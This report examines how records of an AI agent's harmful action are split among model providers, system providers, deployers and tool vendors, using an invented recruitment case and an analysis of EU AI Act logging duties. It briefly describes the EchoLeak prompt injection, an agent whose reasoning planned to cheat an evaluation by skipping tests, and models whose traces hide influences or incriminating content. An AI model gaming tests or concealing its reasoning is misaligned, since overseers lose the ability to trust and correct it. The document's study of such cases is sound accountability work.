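# AI agent failures whose records are split among model providers, deployers and tool vendors

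## The records one agent action leaves, and who holds them

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input, usually with a language model that can access outside services. When an agent causes harm, such as by sending a wrong payment or deleting a database, investigators use logs to reconstruct what it did, in what order, on whose authority and why. These logs are usually split among the company that runs the model, the company that sells the agent, and the services the agent uses. How much investigators can establish depends on what each party kept and whether anyone can combine the records.

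### How an agent acts, and through whom

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the scaffold as the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model, and describes the agent's work as a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task and some context. The model returns text, which often contains a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like search the web, run code or send an email. The scaffold passes the request to the right service and includes the result in its next call to the model. The loop repeats until a stop condition is met, which can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

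Up to five parties are involved in that loop or affected by it. The model provider runs the model and answers the scaffold's calls, usually through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The system provider builds the agent product and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its work. A tool vendor runs a service that the agent calls to act, such as email or payments. An outside party is affected by what the agent does but has no contract with those who run it. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

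The model provider and the system provider are often different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

This makes the word "provider" easy to misread in European law. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Both the company that sells a recruitment agent and the company whose model it runs on can therefore be "providers". The Act's term for the first is "downstream provider", which the list of definitions published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes as a company that integrates a model into an AI system, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract. The Act's logging duties for providers of high-risk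 systems fall on the company that sells the system, which may never have run the model.

### One rejection email, five records

In an invented case, an employer buys a recruitment agent from a system provider and uses it to screen 260 applicants for payroll clerk jobs. The agent runs on another company's model and sends its emails through a third company's mail service. On Monday 9 November 2026, the hiring manager types an instruction to reject anyone with less than three years of payroll experience. On Tuesday, the agent rejects forty applicants who have at least three years.

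The fault is in the scaffold, whose file converter passes on only the first page of each CV. These forty people listed their payroll jobs on the second page. Nobody involved knows this yet. Applicant 217 is one of the forty, and sending her rejection email leaves five records.

| Record and holder | Sample fields | Time on Tuesday (UTC) | Identifier | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
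| R1, inference record: model provider | customer account, model version, full input text, reasoning, output with tool call | 09:14:07 | msg_01Vx8, toolu_01Kd3 | From what input, and for what stated reason? |
| R2, agent trace: system provider | step number, converter output, text sent to the model, tool call, "waiting for approval" | 09:14:09 | run-5583, toolu_01Kd3 | Which steps, in what order? |
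| R3, instruction and approval log: employer | Monday's instruction, name of approving user, "40 rejections", decision | 10:02:41 | batch-77 | On whose authority? |
| R4, tool execution record: mail service | API key, sender, recipient, subject, status "sent" | 10:02:44 | req-9f2c | What did the agent actually do? |
| R5, effect record: applicant's mailbox | sender, subject, body, time of arrival | 10:02:47 | mail-7731 | With what effect? |

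The email begins with a model call, in which the scaffold sends the manager's instruction and the text of the CV to the model provider, and the model returns a request to send a rejection. R1 holds both sides of that exchange, including the truncated CV exactly as the model received it, so it is the best evidence of the input. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to trace a harmful agent back to its owner, assumes a log of this kind, with an input, an output, a time, a session identifier and an account for every call. It also notes that the model provider sees only what crosses its API, and not the agent's external actions, its tools, or anything the scaffold did to the data beforehand. So the model provider in the example cannot tell that the CV had a second page, or whether any email went out. The account in R1 belongs to the system provider,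 and the employer's name appears in the record only if the scaffold included it in the prompt.

R2, the system provider's record, starts on the other side of the API. The scaffold copies the tool call and its identifier from the model's response, which gives R1 and R2 one value in common. It then pauses the run for approval. If the system provider logs both its converter's output and the model's, the fault is easiest to find in R2, which shows two pages going into the converter and one coming out. If it logs only the model's side, R2 shows a reasonable decision about a short CV. The system provider cannot see why the manager approves the batch, or what happens to the email after the mail service accepts it. Even its copy of the input may be incomplete, because a model provider can add its own instructions. Kirgis and colleagues, writing about agents under test, note that the context is spread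 over several components, including the scaffold and the model provider, which can make it hard to establish exactly what input the agent received.

At 10:02 the hiring manager opens a list of forty names, each with a one-line reason for rejection, and approves all forty rejections with a single click. The record of that approval, R3, is the only one of the five that shows a person exercising authority. It lets the employer show who approved the rejections and on what summary, but the employer cannot see the text that the model received. It therefore cannot tell from its own log whether the agent applied Monday's instruction correctly or malfunctioned.

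The scaffold now calls the mail service. A tool call in R1 or R2 is only a request, which can fail, time out or go through twice. R4 is the evidence that the service acted on this request. The mail service receives a valid key and a well-formed message. It has no access to the approval or the reason for the rejection, and the request may not show that a model wrote it.

Three seconds later the email arrives. The applicant can prove what it said and when it came. She also has her complete CV, which possibly no company in the chain still holds in readable form. She cannot see that an agent was involved. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, most agents do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. She does know which employer to write to, while many outside parties don't know whom to contact. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of a service flooded with requests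 by an unknown agent and a person called by a scam agent. Such parties can record the actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, but these records don't identify the model provider, the session or the account behind the agent. No log records the more serious effect on applicant 217, which is that she missed out on an interview.

The tianpan.co blog post *The Audit Trail Mismatch* traces a similar email, a quarterly report sent to a finance chief, through the logs of a chat window, an agent, a tool and an email provider. Each log has its own identifiers and none carry over, so the team matches records by user name and approximate time, using clocks that disagree by several hundred milliseconds. The example is illustrative and the post reports no measurements, but it shows that an authorisation question depends on the difference between what the user asked for and what the tool executed.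 In the recruitment case, that difference appears between R3 and R4, and its explanation is in R1 and R2.

These records raise a problem of trust as well as access. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about multi-agent systems, distinguishes what happened, what caused it and who is answerable for it. Its central argument is that the parties who may be at fault produce the record themselves. That fits the recruitment case fairly well. The model provider, the system provider, the employer and the mail service might each have to answer for the forty rejections, and each writes and stores its own log, so R5 is the only record held by someone who would not have to answer for them.

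Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already follow a single incident across companies using platform records, financial trails and legal process. They worry that agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them, because each incident needs its own investigation, with its own permissions and delays. They also grant that human attackers create the same difficulty.

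### What an investigator needs besides logs

An investigator who obtained all five records would know that the model received one page, but she might still not know why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what else she would want. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes back from the final error, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available on that occasion. Cognitive errors are visible lapses in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that a model thinks as a person does. In the case of the forty rejections, the faulty converter would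 count as a system factor that led to a decision on insufficient information.

To test such explanations, they ask for three categories of information. The first is activity logs, meaning every input and output of the model and of each scaffold component, with times and identifiers. R1, R2 and the manager's instruction in R3 fall in this category. Logging each component matters in the example because a log of the model alone would miss the converter.

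The second category, system documentation and access, covers the exact model version, the settings, and the change logs for the model and scaffold. In serious cases it also includes access to the system itself, so that investigators can run the incident again. R1 to R5 contain hardly any of this. Yet one line in the system provider's change log, "new file converter, 6 November", would probably lead investigators to the fault faster than forty agent traces. To rerun applicant 217's case with her second page restored, they would need the scaffold from one company and the same version of the model from another.

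The third category, tool information, covers which tool and version the agent used, what actions the tool allowed, how the agent gained access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors. R4 covers part of this. Ezell and colleagues point out that some of these facts may be missing from activity logs. For example, the logs of an agent that works through a browser may consist of snapshots, which may not show whether someone accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

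Much of this material is sensitive, so the framework divides it by audience. An incident report should contain redacted logs, version numbers and links to public documentation. Companies should keep the complete logs and hand them over when an investigator asks. The framework is a proposal that has not been tested on a body of real incidents, and it addresses "developers and deployers". In the recruitment case, "developer" covers two companies with separate records, and the mail service is neither a developer nor a deployer.

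Ezell and colleagues try the framework on one real case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and when Copilot processed it, the underlying model could reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Security researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish in outline that the scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output.

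Ezell and colleagues could not establish why EchoLeak worked, because neither the design of the scaffold's defences nor a good description of which emails would have worked is public. They also could not tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults need different repairs. They write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences, including the patch, to determine which fault occurred. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the patch was adequate. Confidentiality was enough to obstruct the analysis of EchoLeak even without a split between companies, so investigators start from a worse position when several companies hold the records.

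### Withheld reasoning traces

One record on that list is the reasoning trace, a text in which many current models work towards an answer before giving it. It seems the obvious place to find out why an agent acted. Kirgis and colleagues call it especially important for log analysis because it often reveals an agent's intent before the agent acts on it. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests.

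The main model providers do not hand this text over. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer models return an empty field by default. The short progress notes that some models write between tool calls also come back empty or as summaries. A customer who tells the model to set out its internal reasoning in the answer may receive a refusal. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as one reason for summarising.

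OpenAI similarly withholds the raw text of its models' reasoning but offers summaries to customers who opt in, according to its guide *Reasoning models*, which uses GPT-5.5 as its example. Customers can still see how long the reasoning was. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) are reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot read. Google returns what it calls thought summaries on request. Google Cloud's *Thinking* first says that users of its Agent Studio can view the full thinking process, but further down it calls the same view summarised. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, describes the summaries as synthesised versions of the raw thoughts.

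In the recruitment case, the "reasoning" fields in R1 and R2 can therefore differ. The model provider may have the full text, while the system provider has at most a summary, and only if it switched summaries on before anything went wrong. With Anthropic's current defaults, R2 would contain forty empty reasoning fields.

The system provider would also hold forty encrypted copies of the model's reasoning. Anthropic sends an encrypted version of the full reasoning with each response, and the customer must return it unchanged with the result of a tool call so that the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for customers whose data it does not store. A system provider can therefore have the complete reasoning on its own servers and be unable to read it. Both companies document these copies as a way to continue a conversation; whether a model provider would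 decrypt one for an investigator is a separate question.

Models that a company can download and run itself are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models give the raw chain of thought to whoever operates them. It advises against showing this text to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions. A system provider that ran its recruitment agent on such a model would be its own model provider, and would hold both R1 and R2.

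### Stated reasons and true causes

Even with full access to the trace, investigators could not be sure that the reasons in it produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The trace reads "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers debug the wrong fault. In experiments, researchers have planted hints to the answer in a model's input and checked whether the trace acknowledged them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues from 2025, in which the traces of reasoning models that relied on such a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. The same review describes reasoning models as more faithful than models without a reasoning stage, though far from perfect. Newer models' traces are not necessarily more revealing.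 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace.

The closest evidence to the recruitment case comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models act as screening agents, deciding whether to interview candidates from a set of 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. They changed one detail at a time, such as a first name or a pronoun, and counted how often the decision flipped. They classed a factor as unstated if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

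All seven models showed at least one unstated effect of gender or race. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points and, in this task, favoured women and candidates with names or other cues associated with Black Americans. In a parallel test on loans, adding one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on an application with identical finances. The reasoning never mentioned religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

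All seven models date from 2025, and about a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected across their three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero. The models also cited the factor openly in many other instances. But the finding still affects what applicant 217 could learn. Suppose she suspects that her name counted against her, and the trace reads "no payroll experience listed". That is true of the page the model received, but the trace would probably read the same if her name had changed the decision. An effect of 3 to 5 points cannot be detected from one rejection. Someone would have to run the same model on many applications with only the names changed. They would need the exact input from R1, the scaffold from the system provider and continued access to a model version that its provider may since have retired.

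## What the EU AI Act requires: who designs the logs and who keeps them

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems, and logging is one of them. The system provider must build the system so that it can record events automatically. The system provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The forty rejections of November 2026 would come before both dates.

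### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, but they easily fit its definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that assessment bodies are qualified to check. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on the same tests as for any other AI system.

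Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk because of its use or its place in a product. Annex III lists the uses, in areas that include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The product rule covers AI that serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess before sale. The amendment added to Article 6 that AI does not count as a safety component if it only provides convenience, user assistance or automation and has no bearing on safety.

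Most agents meet neither condition. Annex III does not list coding assistants, browsing agents or general office assistants, and these are not safety components of regulated products. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act). This definition does not include how much damage an agent could do, so a coding agent that is able to delete a company's customer database can fall outside the logging duties.

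Even in an Annex III area, a system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. An agent that renames CV files might qualify, but one that scores the applicants probably would not. The system provider makes this assessment itself and must document it before putting the system on the market. National authorities can ask to see the document.

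A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25(1), this happens when a company changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. An employer that bought a general office agent and set it to screen job applicants would probably fall under the rule on changed purposes. It would then have to ensure that the agent met the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, even though another company wrote the software.

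The original provider has to help in such a case. The amendment reworded Article 25(2) to specify that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and a cautious vendor of general agents has good reason to include one.

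### The new dates, and systems already on the market

According to the amendment, the rules were delayed because both the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that will supervise those systems were late. Most of these rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education companies based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, warns that commentary that assumes the old date is now wrong.

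The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These contain Articles 12, 13, 19, 21, 25 and 26, which deal with designing, keeping and sharing logs. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and serious incidents, are in a later chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so on a plain reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. However, they can have little effect before December 2027, because both concern high-risk systems and the amendment also postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

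The logging rules for AI in products may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include most of the logging provisions. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct regime. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, including the substance of Articles 12, 19, 72 and 73. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

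Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's recitals, a provider that lawfully supplied even one unit of a given type and model before that date can keep supplying others without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the customer of such a system would not have to keep logs under the Act either. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

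How long an agent could stay exempt under this rule depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the 2024 Act treats this as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. System providers replace underlying models and add tools far more often than manufacturers redesign medical devices. Some of those changes could well end the exemption, but neither the Act nor the amendment mentions such updates. A recruitment agent on sale today could therefore remain outside the logging rules well after December 2027.

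### What the system must be able to record

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces in full. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Article 16 makes the system provider responsible for meeting this design requirement. In an agent, the logging function would normally be part of the scaffold.

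Article 12(2) sets three purposes that the logging must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the system provider to monitor the system after sale, as Article 72 requires;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation, as Article 26(5) requires.

All three purposes concern supervising a system over time. The list does not include finding the cause of a particular harm, although the paragraph's general aim is a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A log that serves these purposes well would often help an investigator too. But a provider could argue that monitoring requires records of error rates and unusual outputs, but not the full text of every model call.

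Article 12(3) prescribes actual fields, and only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. The logs of these systems must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use starts and ends;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

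The last field corresponds to another rule for such systems, which normally requires two qualified people to confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The list is a fair model for what a minimum record could contain, because it ties an input to a result and to the people who accepted it. In the recruitment case, such a record would link the truncated CV to the rejection and the hiring manager's approval. But Article 12 sets no minimum fields for a recruitment agent. The system provider decides which events are relevant and how much detail to record.

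Article 12 also leaves the format of the logs open. It does not require identifiers, so a system provider can comply without recording any value that would match an entry in a tool vendor's log. And it does not require safeguards against alteration, such as write-once storage or a copy held by an independent party. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does not mention logs or address a company that edits its own logs.

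Guidance may fill some of these gaps. The aai-institute's engineering guide to record-keeping suggests logging inputs and outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes by users, and defining who may access the logs. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has its own guide to records under the Act. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, and the amendment added Article 26, so the guidelines should also address how deployers keep logs. Technical standards could matter more, because a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. If such a standard prescribed a log format and common identifiers, many providers would probably adopt them even though Article 12 requires neither.

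### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires system providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems automatically generate, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces, places the same duty on deployers, with the same limit and nearly identical wording.

The Act does not define control, so who must keep the logs depends largely on how the companies have set up the product. If the agent runs on the system provider's servers and the deployer uses it through a browser, the system provider will control most of the logs. If the deployer installs the agent on its own servers, the logs may stay there, and the deployer must keep them. If the deployer can export logs from the product, both companies may hold copies and both may have to keep them. Neither article requires one company to give the other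 a copy. A model provider or tool vendor has no duty to keep logs under these articles unless it is also the system provider or the deployer.

The retention period must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and at least six months. A longer period would be easy to defend for a system whose mortgage decisions have effects lasting decades, but the Act sets no specific period beyond the minimum. Other EU or national law can override the six months, and both articles specifically mention data protection law. Agents' logs often contain personal data such as CVs, which data protection law may require a company to delete once it no longer needs them. The articles also do not state when the period begins, though the natural reading is that it runs separately for each entry from the moment the system writes it.

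The Act is much stricter about documentation. Article 18 requires the system provider to keep the technical documentation and the records of its quality management system for ten years after it puts the system on the market. A system provider may therefore have to show, eight years later, how its agent was supposed to evaluate candidates, even though it lawfully deleted the log of a particular evaluation after six months.

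Where EU financial services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution must keep its logs as part of the documentation it maintains under that law. In practice, its sector's rules on records determine how it stores the logs and for how long. Because the rule applies only to financial institutions, a bank that buys a credit-scoring agent from a software company keeps its logs with its financial records, while the software company must keep the logs it controls for at least the ordinary six months.

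### What the companies must tell each other

Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let a deployer collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 12 lets the system provider choose its log format, but the provider therefore has to explain that format to its customers.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and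 the authorities. Article 26(5) does not require the deployer to attach its logs to these reports.

Article 72 requires the system provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Since deployers "may" provide it, the article is a weak basis for demanding a customer's logs, and the contract will usually determine whether they do. The amendment loosened the article slightly. The Commission originally had to impose a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan, but now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

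Article 25(4) covers model providers and tool vendors. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose models, tools, services, components or processes it uses in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2024 version did not list AI models, but the amendment added them, as a comparison with the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. This makes it hard for a model provider to argue that the article does not apply to it.

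Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Volunteers who maintain a free and open-source file converter, for example, have no obligations to the system provider under this article. The exemption does not cover developers of general-purpose AI models, even if they release their models under an open licence.

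This article reaches further across company boundaries than any other provision relevant to logs, but it does not mention them, and its effect depends on what the parties put in writing. A system provider could use it to negotiate access to inference records or a longer retention period, arguing that it needs them to investigate incidents. A model provider could answer that Article 19 covers only the logs under the system provider's own control, and that documentation is enough for compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers of tools, services, components or processes. The sentence granting this power does not list models, even after the amendment.

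The amendment added a penalty for breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4). The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of most other provider and deployer duties, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover according to Eduverse's guide.

### Serious incidents and access for authorities

The Act's strongest investigative duty begins with a serious incident. The term covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

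- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that unlawfully discriminated between job applicants could meet this definition, but one that rejected applicants because of a faulty file converter might not, unless the fault also led to a breach of their rights.

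Under Article 73, the system provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives the evidence some protection, because it would stop a provider from quietly replacing the faulty converter to test a theory. But the restriction applies to the system, and Article 73 does not separately require anyone to preserve logs that are about to expire. If the deployer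 cannot reach the provider, the deployer must take over these duties as far as they fit its position.

In less serious cases, Article 20(2) also requires a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer that reported the problem. This is the closest the Act comes to a joint investigation, and it does not include the model provider or the tool vendor.

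If a competent authority makes a reasoned request under Article 21, the system provider must give it access to the automatically generated logs, again only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The authority must keep what it receives confidential. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who must be able to give the same access. Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with authorities in any action concerning the system, but does not mention logs. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request information through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for it where necessary.

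The amendment also created a power to order record retention, but only for a limited group of systems. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside. It is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems under the office's responsibility report serious incidents to it, and it can order them to keep all data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance. The amendment lists this power in addition to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that national authorities have no equivalent under the Act. The express power to stop records from expiring therefore applies mainly where one company or group runs both the model and the agent and already holds the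 inference record and the agent trace. It usually does not cover cases like the recruitment one, where the model and the agent come from separate companies.

People affected by a decision have no right to the logs under any of these articles. They can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, and Article 86 lets them obtain an explanation of an individual decision that relied on an Annex III system.

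The table sets out the position for a high-risk agent whose model provider, system provider and deployer are separate companies.

| Party | Designs the logging | Must keep logs | May see logs | Must hand over logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System provider | Yes (Articles 12 and 16) | Those under its control, for at least six months (Article 19) | Its own, and any data that deployers supply (Article 72) | To a competent authority, on a reasoned request (Article 21) |
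| Deployer | No | Those under its control, for at least six months (Article 26(6)) | Its own, with the help of the provider's instructions (Article 13(3)(f)) | No express duty; must report risks and incidents and cooperate with authorities (Article 26(5) and (12)) |
| Model provider or tool vendor | No | No duty under Articles 19 or 26 | Its own | Only what its written agreement with the system provider specifies (Article 25(4)) |
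| Market surveillance authority | No | No | The system provider's, on a reasoned request (Article 21) | Must give bodies that protect fundamental rights access to information they need (Article 77) |
| Person affected by a decision | No | No | No right under these articles; may complain or request an explanation (Articles 85 and 86) | No |

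## Where the Act's duties leave records uncovered

Suppose the forty rejections happen in November 2028 and the recruitment agent first went on sale that year, so all the logging articles apply. The companies, the faulty file converter and the five records are the same as before. Which of those records the Act would preserve depends partly on whose servers run the agent.

### The five records under two hosting arrangements

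| Record | Must the agent be able to log it (Article 12)? | Who must keep it if the system provider hosts the agent? | Who must keep it if the employer hosts the agent? | Who can demand it under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, inference record | Probably not, since the model provider's servers write it | Nobody | Nobody, unless the employer also runs the model | Possibly the AI Office, at a national authority's request |
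| R2, agent trace | Yes, but the system provider chooses the events | System provider | Employer | National authority |
| R3, instruction and approval log | In part, with no duty to name the approver | Whoever holds it, if the agent writes it | Whoever holds it, if the agent writes it | National authority |
| R4, tool execution record | No | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |
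| R5, effect record | No | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The agent trace, R2, has the best protection. But if the employer hosts the agent, it has the log without the knowledge needed to read it. The employer has forty traces from a file converter it has never heard of. The system provider knows the converter but has no traces, so an authority that demands logs from the provider under Article 21 would get nothing.

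The authority would then have to turn to the employer, whose only express duty is to cooperate. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 gives the authority a stronger basis, because it lets authorities require companies to supply relevant documents and data. The European Commission's *Article 74* shows that the AI Act extends this regulation to AI systems and their operators, including deployers. Article 74 also gives authorities access to the provider's documentation, its training and test data and, if those are not enough to determine whether the system complies, its source code. In this case the converter's code might reveal the fault even if nobody had kept a log.

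The Act's duties cover R3 only if the agent writes it. If the hiring manager approves the rejections on the agent's own screen, the approval is an event in the high-risk system, and whoever holds the log must keep it. If she approves them in the employer's own HR software or by replying to an email, neither Article 19 nor Article 26 applies to the record.

R1 is arguably a log of the high-risk system too, because the model is part of that system. This would make little difference, since neither company with a duty to keep the log controls it. An authority has one route to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that cannot finish an investigation for lack of "certain information related to the general-purpose AI model" can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, but it can only obtain records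 that still exist. The quoted phrase most naturally refers to documentation and test results, though it could also cover what the model received and returned at 09:14 on a particular Tuesday.

The Act does not cover R4 or R5. The mail service writes R4 for its own purposes, and applicant 217 may delete R5 at any time.

Data protection law also entitles her to ask the employer herself for the personal data it holds about her. That should cover the truncated CV and the reason for her rejection, if anyone still has them. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agent workflows involve several companies with different roles under data protection law, and finds no shared mechanism for gathering evidence across them. The employer would have to ask the system provider, which would have to ask the model provider.

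An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is in a much simpler position, because it controls both R1 and R2 and must keep both. *Right to History* (2026) considers the extreme case of an agent on a personal computer, and argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider who controls the log. The objection is fair but matters little for private use, because someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act and so has no duty to keep any records.

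### Supplier logs and what a contract can secure

The limit "under their control" can thus leave two companies responsible for keeping the same log, or none. Having two is the lesser problem, although each may assume that the other is keeping the log. No company is responsible for keeping R1 or R4. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) writes that a system provider that reaches a model or tool through an API typically has no access to the logs made there. A system provider that rents the model from a cloud company may have partial access or none.

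The best answer to this is the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a system provider and its suppliers. Schnurr proposes that such agreements cover three things:

- whether the supplier generates logs about the high-risk system's operation, and how extensive they are;
- the sharing of relevant logs when the system provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring after sale, with protection for trade secrets;
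- access to logs when the supplier provides its product as a cloud service.

Article 19 gives the system provider only a weak claim to R1. The provider would do better to rely on its duty to investigate serious incidents under Article 73, which has no exception for evidence held elsewhere. However, as Schnurr notes, Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to cooperate, so any such obligation has to come from Article 25(4).

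Trade secrets are a likely objection. Article 25(5), which protects them, refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to paragraph 4 (European Commission, *Article 25*). However, a recital extends similar protection to suppliers, and R1 could well contain instructions that the model provider added and considers confidential. Schnurr suggests giving the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party instead, but finds no separate legal basis for this in the current Article 25(4).

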